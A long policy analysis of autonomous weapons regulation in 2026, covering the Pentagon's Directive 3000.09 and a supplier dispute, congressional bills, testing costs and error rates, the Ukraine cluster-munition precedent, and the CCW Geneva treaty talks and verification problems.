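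The dispute had nothing to do with scarce munitions. It had reportedly gone on for months when Trump issued his order, a day before the United States attacked Iran. It also has little direct bearing on cheap drones, because their guidance software runs on a small onboard computer, while Claude is a large general-purpose model that runs in data centres. In April the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any such model inside an autonomous weapon.

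But the dispute seems to have influenced the new policy. In the June memorandum, Trump tells agencies to make sure no company can block the use of an AI system the military depends on. If the revised directive follows that policy, a supplier's doubts about reliability will carry less weight, and the Pentagon's own tests will matter more.

### Why officials want looser rules

Officials most often give speed and competition as their reasons. In the memorandum, Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and for depending on single vendors. He also complains, without naming China, that competitors are developing autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the military needs to meet surging demand for AI. In a January speech at SpaceX, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect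 alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its makers intend.

Officials mention cost too, but mostly when discussing drone purchases, as in the mission of the Autonomous Warfare Command. In November, Hegseth reissued his instructions to speed up approvals for counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The instructions are a response to swarms of cheap drones. They probably affect ordinary purchasing more than they affect Directive 3000.09, since most counter-drone weapons are exempt from the directive's senior review.

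The memorandum doesn't mention scarce munitions. This is only weak evidence that shortages did not prompt it, because the administration was publicly denying that stocks were low and could hardly have cited their depletion as a reason. The timing is stronger evidence, since Hegseth made his speech in January, before the Iran war. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) had reported in November 2023 that a programme aimed at China might bring such decisions forward.

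The 2023 revision had even less to do with the battlefield. It came 11 months into the war in Ukraine, but Michael Horowitz, whose office handled it, told reporters that the timing was set by a requirement that the Pentagon reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, according to Breaking Defense.

### Civilians, allies and friendly fire

Supporters of autonomous weapons point out that the directive never banned them. Horowitz told Breaking Defense and other reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". This doesn't add much to the case for loosening the rules, because the only barrier the directive creates is the time and effort that reviews take, and the Pentagon doesn't publish how long they take. The 2023 version may even have made reviews easier to start, since one specialist told Breaking Defense that under the old version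 it wasn't clear how to start one or whom to ask.

A better argument for autonomous weapons is that accurate ones can spare civilians. Trump makes this point in the memorandum, and it is plausible when the alternative is unguided artillery. But an accurate weapon can still select the wrong target, and how often it does so depends on where a commander uses it. Suppose software recognises every military vehicle but also mistakes one civilian vehicle in 100 for a military one. On a stretch of the front with ten military vehicles for every civilian one, about one attack in 1,000 would hit civilians. On a road with 100 civilian vehicles for every military one, half of the attacks would hit civilians.

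The same software could therefore be better than a human crew in one place and disastrous in another. This is a good reason for the directive's limits on time and area, and for its rule that a weapon needs a new review before the services use it in substantially different surroundings. These safeguards are most at risk in a shortage, because commanders will want to use whatever they have wherever they need it.

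Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine veteran, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June 2026 that a rushed update to the directive could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. His six questions included how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and which staff would deal with harm to civilians. He also asked whether adversaries might deliberately cause an accident, perhaps by tricking a hastily fielded weapon, so that a host country would close its bases to American forces. This risk would grow if cheap drones replaced long-range missiles, because forces would have to launch many of them from allied territory.

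The senior review would not have covered the weapons involved in the best-known accidents. The Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003 were supervised defensive weapons of a kind that the 2012 directive exempts from the review. The testing rules still cover exempt weapons, so Gallego's concern about testing applies to far more weapons than his concern about the review.

Human Rights Watch calls even the 2023 version an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The privacy group EPIC is similarly critical of the June order in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), writing that the administration only pays lip service to civil liberties.

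### What Congress might put into law

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write much of the directive into law, including the judgment standard and the review process, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Autonomous weapons would have to allow for supervision, give operators a way to stop an attack, and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. The draft would ban AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons, but it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy.

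The supervision rule could matter most. If the final law required a working means of stopping every attack, it would rule out drones designed to keep seeking and attacking targets after jamming cuts their link to operators. The current directive permits such drones with senior approval.

The committee's text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill that Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced. The bill differs from the directive in several ways that would matter during a shortage.

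| | 2023 directive | Coons–Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Three senior officials at each stage | One under secretary, who consults the vice chairman before fielding |
| How long approval lasts | No limit | Three years |
| Emergency waiver | Covers the whole senior review | Covers only the updated legal review |
| Supervised defence against equipment | Skips the senior review but must pass tests | Exempt from nearly all of the bill |

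The bill would allow much less in an emergency than the directive does. The under secretary could postpone the updated legal review if a weapon is going to a real conflict, but could not skip the rest of the process. The bill allows the postponement "for longer than one year", which may be a drafting error for "no longer than". Another clause would let the defence secretary exempt a weapon that no operator continuously monitors, if a review finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no defence committee objects within 30 days. Thirty days would be a long wait for a commander who has run out of missiles, but Congress would know about the weapon.

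Other senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Adam Schiff, introduced their own bills around the same time. The House draft would require guidelines for software that recommends targets or otherwise influences the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Those guidelines would cover cases where a person formally approves every attack but relies on a machine to find the targets, as some Ukrainian pilots already do.

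### Reviewing software that changes every month

The Pentagon's review suits a few expensive programmes that change slowly. Buying 340,000 identical drones would not add to the reviewers' work, because one approval covers them all, but frequent software updates would. If ten companies each updated their targeting software every month, the three officials would face 120 versions a year. They could treat every new defence against decoys as a substantial change and fall far behind, or treat none as substantial and let the software become very different from what they approved.

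An update could also make a hand-flown drone autonomous after troops have it. The directive requires a new review in that case and forbids commanders to make such a change without approval. But the Pentagon's purchasing officials check before development and again before fielding whether a weapon is exempt, so after that commanders would largely be policing themselves.

The Pentagon could review the software separately instead of reviewing each drone. CSIS argues that the programs that combine sensor data, select targets and decide when to strike should themselves count as a weapon system. One review could then cover software that runs on many kinds of drone. It would also cover targeting software on a distant server, which today's definitions don't always include. But the same program may behave differently with a cheaper camera or a faster drone, so testers would still have to try each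 combination.

Cheap weapons cost less to test. To be 95 percent confident that a weapon picks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 attacks, testers need about 3,000 attacks in a row without a mistake. If each attack used up a drone at Drone Dominance's average price of $3,200, the tests would cost $9.6 million. With Tomahawks, they would cost nearly $11 billion and use up almost as many missiles as the United States had before the Iran war. Repeating the drone tests for one new version every month would cost about $115 million a year, a tenth of the Drone Dominance budget. Using simulations and reusing drones that survive would lower the cost, but the results would hold only for conditions like those in the tests.

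On the other hand, a large fleet needs a lower error rate. If software chose the targets for all 340,000 drones and was wrong once in 1,000 attacks, it would attack 340 wrong targets. At the same rate, a weapon fired 850 times, as the Tomahawk was in the spring, would attack about one wrong target. The directive's criteria for approval don't include how many weapons the services plan to use, so both weapons could pass with the same test result.

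Testing on this scale also needs people to run it and check the results. The Pentagon's test office approves test plans only for major programmes and others that officials place under its oversight, which could leave out many cheap drones. The Senate committee's draft would make the office responsible for all the autonomous weapons that the new rules cover, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by congressional auditors at GAO, argues that the Pentagon could test faster by copying companies that test in repeated short rounds. The Pentagon may therefore be able to test both quickly and carefully, but only if it has enough testers.

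The same auditors surveyed ten officials from ten military AI projects in 2026, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The staffing figures are stronger evidence of a problem. The division that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

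## Cluster munitions for Ukraine and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

A munitions shortage led the United States to override a limit on cluster munitions, though there is no public sign that the Pentagon has used a shortage to skip its review of an autonomous weapon. On 7 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that it would send Ukraine cluster shells, which burst in the air and scatter dozens of small grenades. Some of the grenades fail to explode and can kill civilians years later. President Joe Biden told CNN that the Ukrainians were "running out of that ammunition, and we're low on it", meaning ordinary 155mm shells.

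### The limit that Biden overrode

Congress had barred the transfer of cluster munitions that leave more than 1 percent of their grenades unexploded. The Pentagon said the shells it chose had a failure rate of no more than 2.35 percent. Biden waived the restriction under the Foreign Assistance Act, which lets a president do so for vital national security interests.

A common American cluster shell carries 72 grenades. If 1 percent failed to explode, the legal limit, 1,000 shells would leave about 720 unexploded grenades. At the Pentagon's failure rate, they would leave about 1,700. The New York Times reported that older Pentagon figures put the failure rate for this type of grenade at 14 percent or more, which would leave at least 10,000. Ukraine promised in writing not to fire the shells into populated urban areas, to record where it used them and to clear the ground after the war.

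More than 100 countries had joined the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans the weapon, but the United States, Ukraine and Russia had not. Britain, Canada and Spain, all members of the treaty and allies of Ukraine, said they opposed using or sending cluster munitions. Germany's president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, who had signed the treaty as foreign minister, said Germany should not block the American decision to send the weapons to Ukraine. The U.S. House of Representatives voted 276 to 147 against a ban on the transfers.

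The transfer is the clearest case of a government citing a shortage to justify relaxing a weapons rule. The shortage was mainly in American depots and factories, since Ukraine's gunners were still firing more shells than Russia's that summer. Biden said the transfer was temporary, until factories made enough ordinary shells, but campaigners tracking the weapon had counted at least seven shipments by October 2024.

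A similar argument had already kept the shells available. In 2008 the Pentagon promised to stop using its less reliable cluster munitions after 2018. In 2017 it dropped the deadline and let commanders use them until it had enough replacements.

The precedent is only a partial guide to autonomous weapons. The cluster shells were already in storage, so they could be shipped within days of a decision. An army can't supply ship-hunting drones that quickly unless someone has already built thousands of them. The transfer also didn't delegate the choice of targets to a machine, because the grenades explode on whatever they land on. The precedent does show that a shortage can persuade a government to accept a weapon it had restricted, and that allies may then object without doing much about it.

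### Why countries left the treaties

In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. That month the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines. They said the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed more freedom to choose weapons. The three Baltic states left the landmine treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February.

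These governments cited the threat from Russia, not a lack of shells or missiles. A bigger threat can raise the stockpile a country needs above what it holds, but none of the four ministers made that argument. The supply problem came afterwards, because the countries had destroyed most of their mines to comply with the treaty. Finland and Lithuania planned to manufacture new ones.

Ukraine's case is closer to a supply argument. When President Zelensky moved to leave the landmine treaty in June 2025, he said mines often had no substitute in defence. But he also stressed that Russia used mines heavily and had never joined the treaty. The United States gave a tactical reason for sending Ukraine anti-personnel mines in November 2024. Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, said Russia had begun to lead its attacks with soldiers on foot, and Ukraine needed something to slow them.

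A country can leave the landmine treaty six months after giving notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war ends. Ukraine was at war, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty doesn't provide for suspension, and several members objected.

### How one country can stop the CCW

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980 and has 128 member states. It is a framework to which members add protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. The newest of its five protocols, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Magnus Løvold reported on the talks throughout the autumn in a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for new rules. His accounts are the most detailed, but his judgements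 lean towards the treaty's supporters.

CCW members decide by consensus, even on procedure, so a single objection can stop a proposal. Before the November conference, Russia refused to agree to the agendas of two routine CCW meetings on mines and explosive remnants unless observers spoke only at the end of the day, and both meetings ended without an agenda. Russia's main target was the European Union, which attends as an observer and has used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. In *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026), Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus has gradually changed from an aspiration into a requirement, which gives any state willing to withhold agreement a great deal of leverage.

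The argument for consensus is that the countries with the most advanced weapons will stay in the talks only if nobody can outvote them. A rule that Russia, the United States and China all accept would cover far more weapons than one they ignore. The system has worked before, as in 1995, when members banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. It works badly when a country with a veto doesn't want any rule.

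### What the November conference was deciding

States had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. A 2023 mandate required a group of government experts to agree on the elements that an instrument might contain, while leaving open what kind of instrument it would be, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Netherlands led the drafting. By September 2026 more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the resulting text. The experts agreed on a set of elements that month, although Løvold describes their report as heavily watered down.

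The Seventh Review Conference, from 16 to 20 November 2026, had to decide the next steps. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028. Both proposals concerned whether to start negotiating a treaty, and neither would have banned anything by itself.

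Published counts of the treaty's supporters vary because they answer different questions.

| Count | What those states supported |
|---|---|
| 163 | A UN committee resolution urging the CCW to move to negotiations on "an instrument" |
| 130 | A legally binding instrument, counted worldwide by campaigners |
| 98 | A legally binding instrument, counted halfway through the conference |
| More than 70 | Negotiations based on the experts' text |
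| 50 | A strict negotiating mandate, in a joint call on 22 October |

The count of 163 votes on 29 October is official, but the resolution didn't specify that the instrument had to be binding. Five countries voted against it: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The figure of 98 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, and the figure of 130 comes from the same campaign, as quoted in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). The campaign has a reason to count generously, but the Swiss summary in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also gives nearly 100 at the conference.

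### How the text shrank

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, which delayed the conference's discussion of autonomous weapons. Most of the bargaining then took place in private. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reconstructs the successive drafts.

| When | What the draft said | Would the result be binding? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028 | Yes |
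| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" to "protocol" | Undecided |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that mostly codifies existing law | Probably |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | In part |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" | Undecided |
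| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Undecided |

Members adopted the last version shortly before 5:00 on 21 November. The experts now have until 2028, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). If they finish a text, any CCW member can still block its adoption.

Campaigners called the result a failure, while the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, called it a "significant step forward". The wording suggests modest progress, since the 2023 mandate covered elements of an instrument and the new one covers the instrument itself. Much of the anger concerned the loss of the word "negotiate", but "elaborate" can also lead to a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution creating a committee "to elaborate a comprehensive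 international convention" on cybercrime, and it adopted that convention in 2024. But the CCW experts, unlike the cybercrime committee, don't know whether they are writing a convention, so they will probably spend much of the two years arguing about it.

### Who objected to what

Russia had the most objections. Løvold reports that in the last hours it rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had opened the week by asking for a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not instructed him to accept negotiations of any kind. These accounts of Russia's position come from unnamed diplomats in a closed meeting, but its vote against the October resolution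 is on the record and is consistent with them.

The United States also opposed a binding treaty, but diplomats told the Guardian that American delegates were looking for wording everyone could accept while Russia was filibustering, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The US government prefers voluntary guidelines and thinks each state should control its own weapons under international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war. It reportedly proposed taking five years to settle a mandate.

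The legal disagreement is about whether existing law is enough. Humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive harm to civilians, whichever weapon they use. Those who think that is sufficient say that a commander who launches a drone is as responsible for its attack as one who fires a shell. Supporters of new rules reply that the law is based on a person making these judgements about a particular attack, and doesn't specify how much a commander must know about a target that software will pick an hour later. As a compromise, the Thursday draft described an instrument that would mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

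Reports conflict on the positions of France and Germany. The Guardian's report on the outcome lists them, with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, among countries that resisted a binding law. Its report two weeks earlier, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), included both in the group of 50 that called for a strict negotiating mandate. They may have wanted negotiations to start but preferred a milder final text, or the later list may be wrong. Britain's position is clearer, since it did not back the group's call and has argued that existing law is sufficient.

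### Did shortages shape these positions?

No one quoted in these accounts based an argument on attrition, cost or scarce munitions. Russia and the United States argued about law and procedure. Brazil's delegate said that the weapons were already in use and that states were late in writing rules. Belgium and Pakistan warned about the credibility of the CCW, and Norway and Egypt discussed the strength and timetable of the mandate. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the third day of the conference, urged states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

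This silence proves little, because governments hide their shortages and the hardest bargaining happened in private. The timing is better evidence, because the previous review conference also failed to agree on treaty negotiations in December 2021, two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The United States rejected a binding treaty and proposed a code of conduct, and Russia also opposed new rules. So both countries already held much the same position before they had used up their missiles.

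Nor do positions in 2026 line up with who was short of munitions.

| Country | Munitions | Position on a binding instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Short of long-range shells and air defence missiles | Support or willingness |
| United States | Short of several expensive missiles | Opposed |
| Russia | Short of some missiles, with factories recovering | Opposed |
| North Korea | Has sent Russia large numbers of shells | Voted against the resolution |
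| China | No reported shortage | Support or willingness |

Ukraine has the strongest practical reason to want no restrictions on autonomous weapons, but the Guardian reports that it is among the states open to a protocol. That may not mean much, because Ukraine risks nothing by expressing willingness when everyone expects Russia to block the proposal. The same is true of China. Others can see a country's real position only when its own vote could decide the outcome.

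Shortages probably made the Geneva talks more important but changed few negotiating positions. The wars that depleted munitions stocks also produced thousands of cheap drones and gave engineers combat footage for training targeting software. According to activists cited by the Associated Press, drones that can strike independently have appeared in some conflicts, but not widely. This fits the evidence from Ukraine better than the claim in the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) that such weapons are already killing civilians and spreading to bad actors.

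### Why an inspector could not tell

Traditional arms control usually relies on inspectors counting objects such as missile silos or tanks, then returning a year later to count them again. Cheap drones are hard to inspect this way because the feature that matters, autonomy, is in their software.

Suppose an inspector opens two FPV drones and finds the same camera, radio and small computer in both. The first has terminal guidance, so its software draws a box around each vehicle in the image, the pilot picks a box, and the drone follows it. The second runs the same program with an added rule that selects the box the software rates most likely to contain a tank. Only the second is an autonomous weapon, but the difference may be a few lines of code or a menu setting.

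Inspectors could check even a large fleet by sampling. If 1 percent of an army's drones carried forbidden software, an inspector who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, whether the army had 30,000 drones or 340,000. The greater difficulty is that the result would be valid only for that day, since technicians could remove the software before the visit and reload it from memory cards afterwards. Governments would also resist letting a rival read the code, because the rival could learn from it which decoys work.

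Battlefield evidence is weak too. A tank hit by an autonomous drone looks much like one hit by a piloted drone, whereas a landmine in a field proves that somebody laid it. Wreckage may not show whether a drone was autonomous either, as with the Russian drone whose computer Ukrainian investigators recovered. Fibre-optic drones are a partial exception because the cable they leave behind shows that the drone had a link to its pilot, although the pilot could still have let software choose the target.

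An army could record each decision, but a one-way attack drone destroys its own records on impact, and jamming stops it from sending them home. The orders that a crew enters before launch are easier to keep, and they could show what kinds of target the drone could attack, where it could search and for how long. A government accused of an unlawful attack could produce those orders. Their absence would itself be suspicious, but keeping them helps only with governments that want to prove their innocence.

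A rule can be useful even if it is hard to verify. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and the landmine treaty relies mostly on members' own reports and on campaigners who check them. Humanitarian law in general works through military manuals, training, lawyers and the occasional trial. A rule on autonomous weapons could work the same way inside armies that take the law seriously. It would do much less to reassure Ukraine about Russia, or the United States about China. A government that expects its enemy to cheat will be reluctant to give up a weapon it may need when its missiles run out.

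### Limits on targets, area and time

The most practical proposals limit what a weapon may do, without settling whether it is autonomous. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately understand, predict or control. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed restricting other autonomous weapons by type of target, how long they operate, area and scale.

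The Franco-Swedish BONUS artillery shell shows how tight these limits can be. It releases two submunitions that scan the ground as they fall and fire at an armoured vehicle if they detect one. Each searches about 32,000 square metres within seconds. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons like this, in part because each submunition detects and engages a single target. The negotiators of this humanitarian treaty therefore treated target-finding by a machine as a safeguard, as long as the weapon met other conditions.

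A drone can search a much larger area, roughly its speed times the width of the strip it can see times the time it spends looking. The table is based on assumed values of two civilian vehicles per square kilometre and software that mistakes one civilian vehicle in 100 for a target. The drones' figures are illustrative.

| Weapon | Area searched | Civilian vehicles it passes | Chance of at least one mistake |
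|---|---|---|---|
| One BONUS submunition | 0.03 km² | 0.06 | Less than 0.1% |
| Small drone at 60 km/h, seeing a 500-metre strip for 10 minutes | 5 km² | 10 | About 10% |
| Long-range drone at 185 km/h, seeing a one-kilometre strip for 10 hours | 1,850 km² | 3,700 | Almost certain |

A drone that finds a real target early would stop searching, so the last two figures are upper bounds. Even with identical software, the danger varies greatly with search time and area. Limiting these would matter more to civilians than a better definition of autonomy. A time limit would also be easier to check for small drones, since a 20-minute battery limits flight time whatever the software does. Long-range drones carry enough fuel for hours, so their time limit would have to apply to the search rather than the flight. A drone could then fly for ten hours to a known place and switch on its targeting sensor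 only for the last few minutes.

Major military powers might accept limits like these more readily than a ban, because some already have similar rules, such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. States could first write such limits into a non-binding text, like the political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states endorsed. Rivals could also reach private understandings. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. American officials said that Donald Trump and Xi discussed human control of autonomous weapons during the week of the Geneva conference.

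### A treaty without the CCW

The Future of Life Institute wants frustrated states to take the issue to another forum, and the head of the Norwegian Red Cross had already urged a parallel process before the conference began. In the first of two models for this, a group of willing governments writes a treaty on its own. Canada began such a process on landmines in October 1996, after the CCW had failed to ban them, and countries signed the treaty 14 months later. Norway began one on cluster munitions in February 2007, and governments adopted that treaty 15 months later. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, cited those 15 months to the Guardian when she dismissed the American timetable.

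The second model is the UN General Assembly, which can vote to start negotiations, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The Assembly also includes about 65 countries that have not joined the CCW. On the last day in Geneva, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair in protest at those countries' exclusion.

Either route would be faster and would probably produce stronger rules, but Russia, the United States and Israel would almost certainly stay out. Supporters answer that a treaty can change the behaviour of countries that never sign it. The last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, Textron, stopped making them in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate, so the shells that Biden sent in 2023 had to come from old stocks. But the treaty banning cluster munitions did not stop him from sending them.

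Autonomous drones would be a harder case, because an army would want them for everyday fighting and could make them from drones it already had. Cluster munitions and landmines also had established replacements when most countries gave them up. A country that has run out of guided missiles, is losing pilots and can't keep a radio link open may see no replacement for software that finds targets.

Drafters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could copy the landmine treaty's wartime clause, so that a member could not leave in the middle of a war. The clause would keep members in the treaty when a shortage made the weapons most attractive, but that might deter countries that expect to fight Russia from joining. Ukraine's suspension of the landmine treaty suggests that some members would find a way around the clause.
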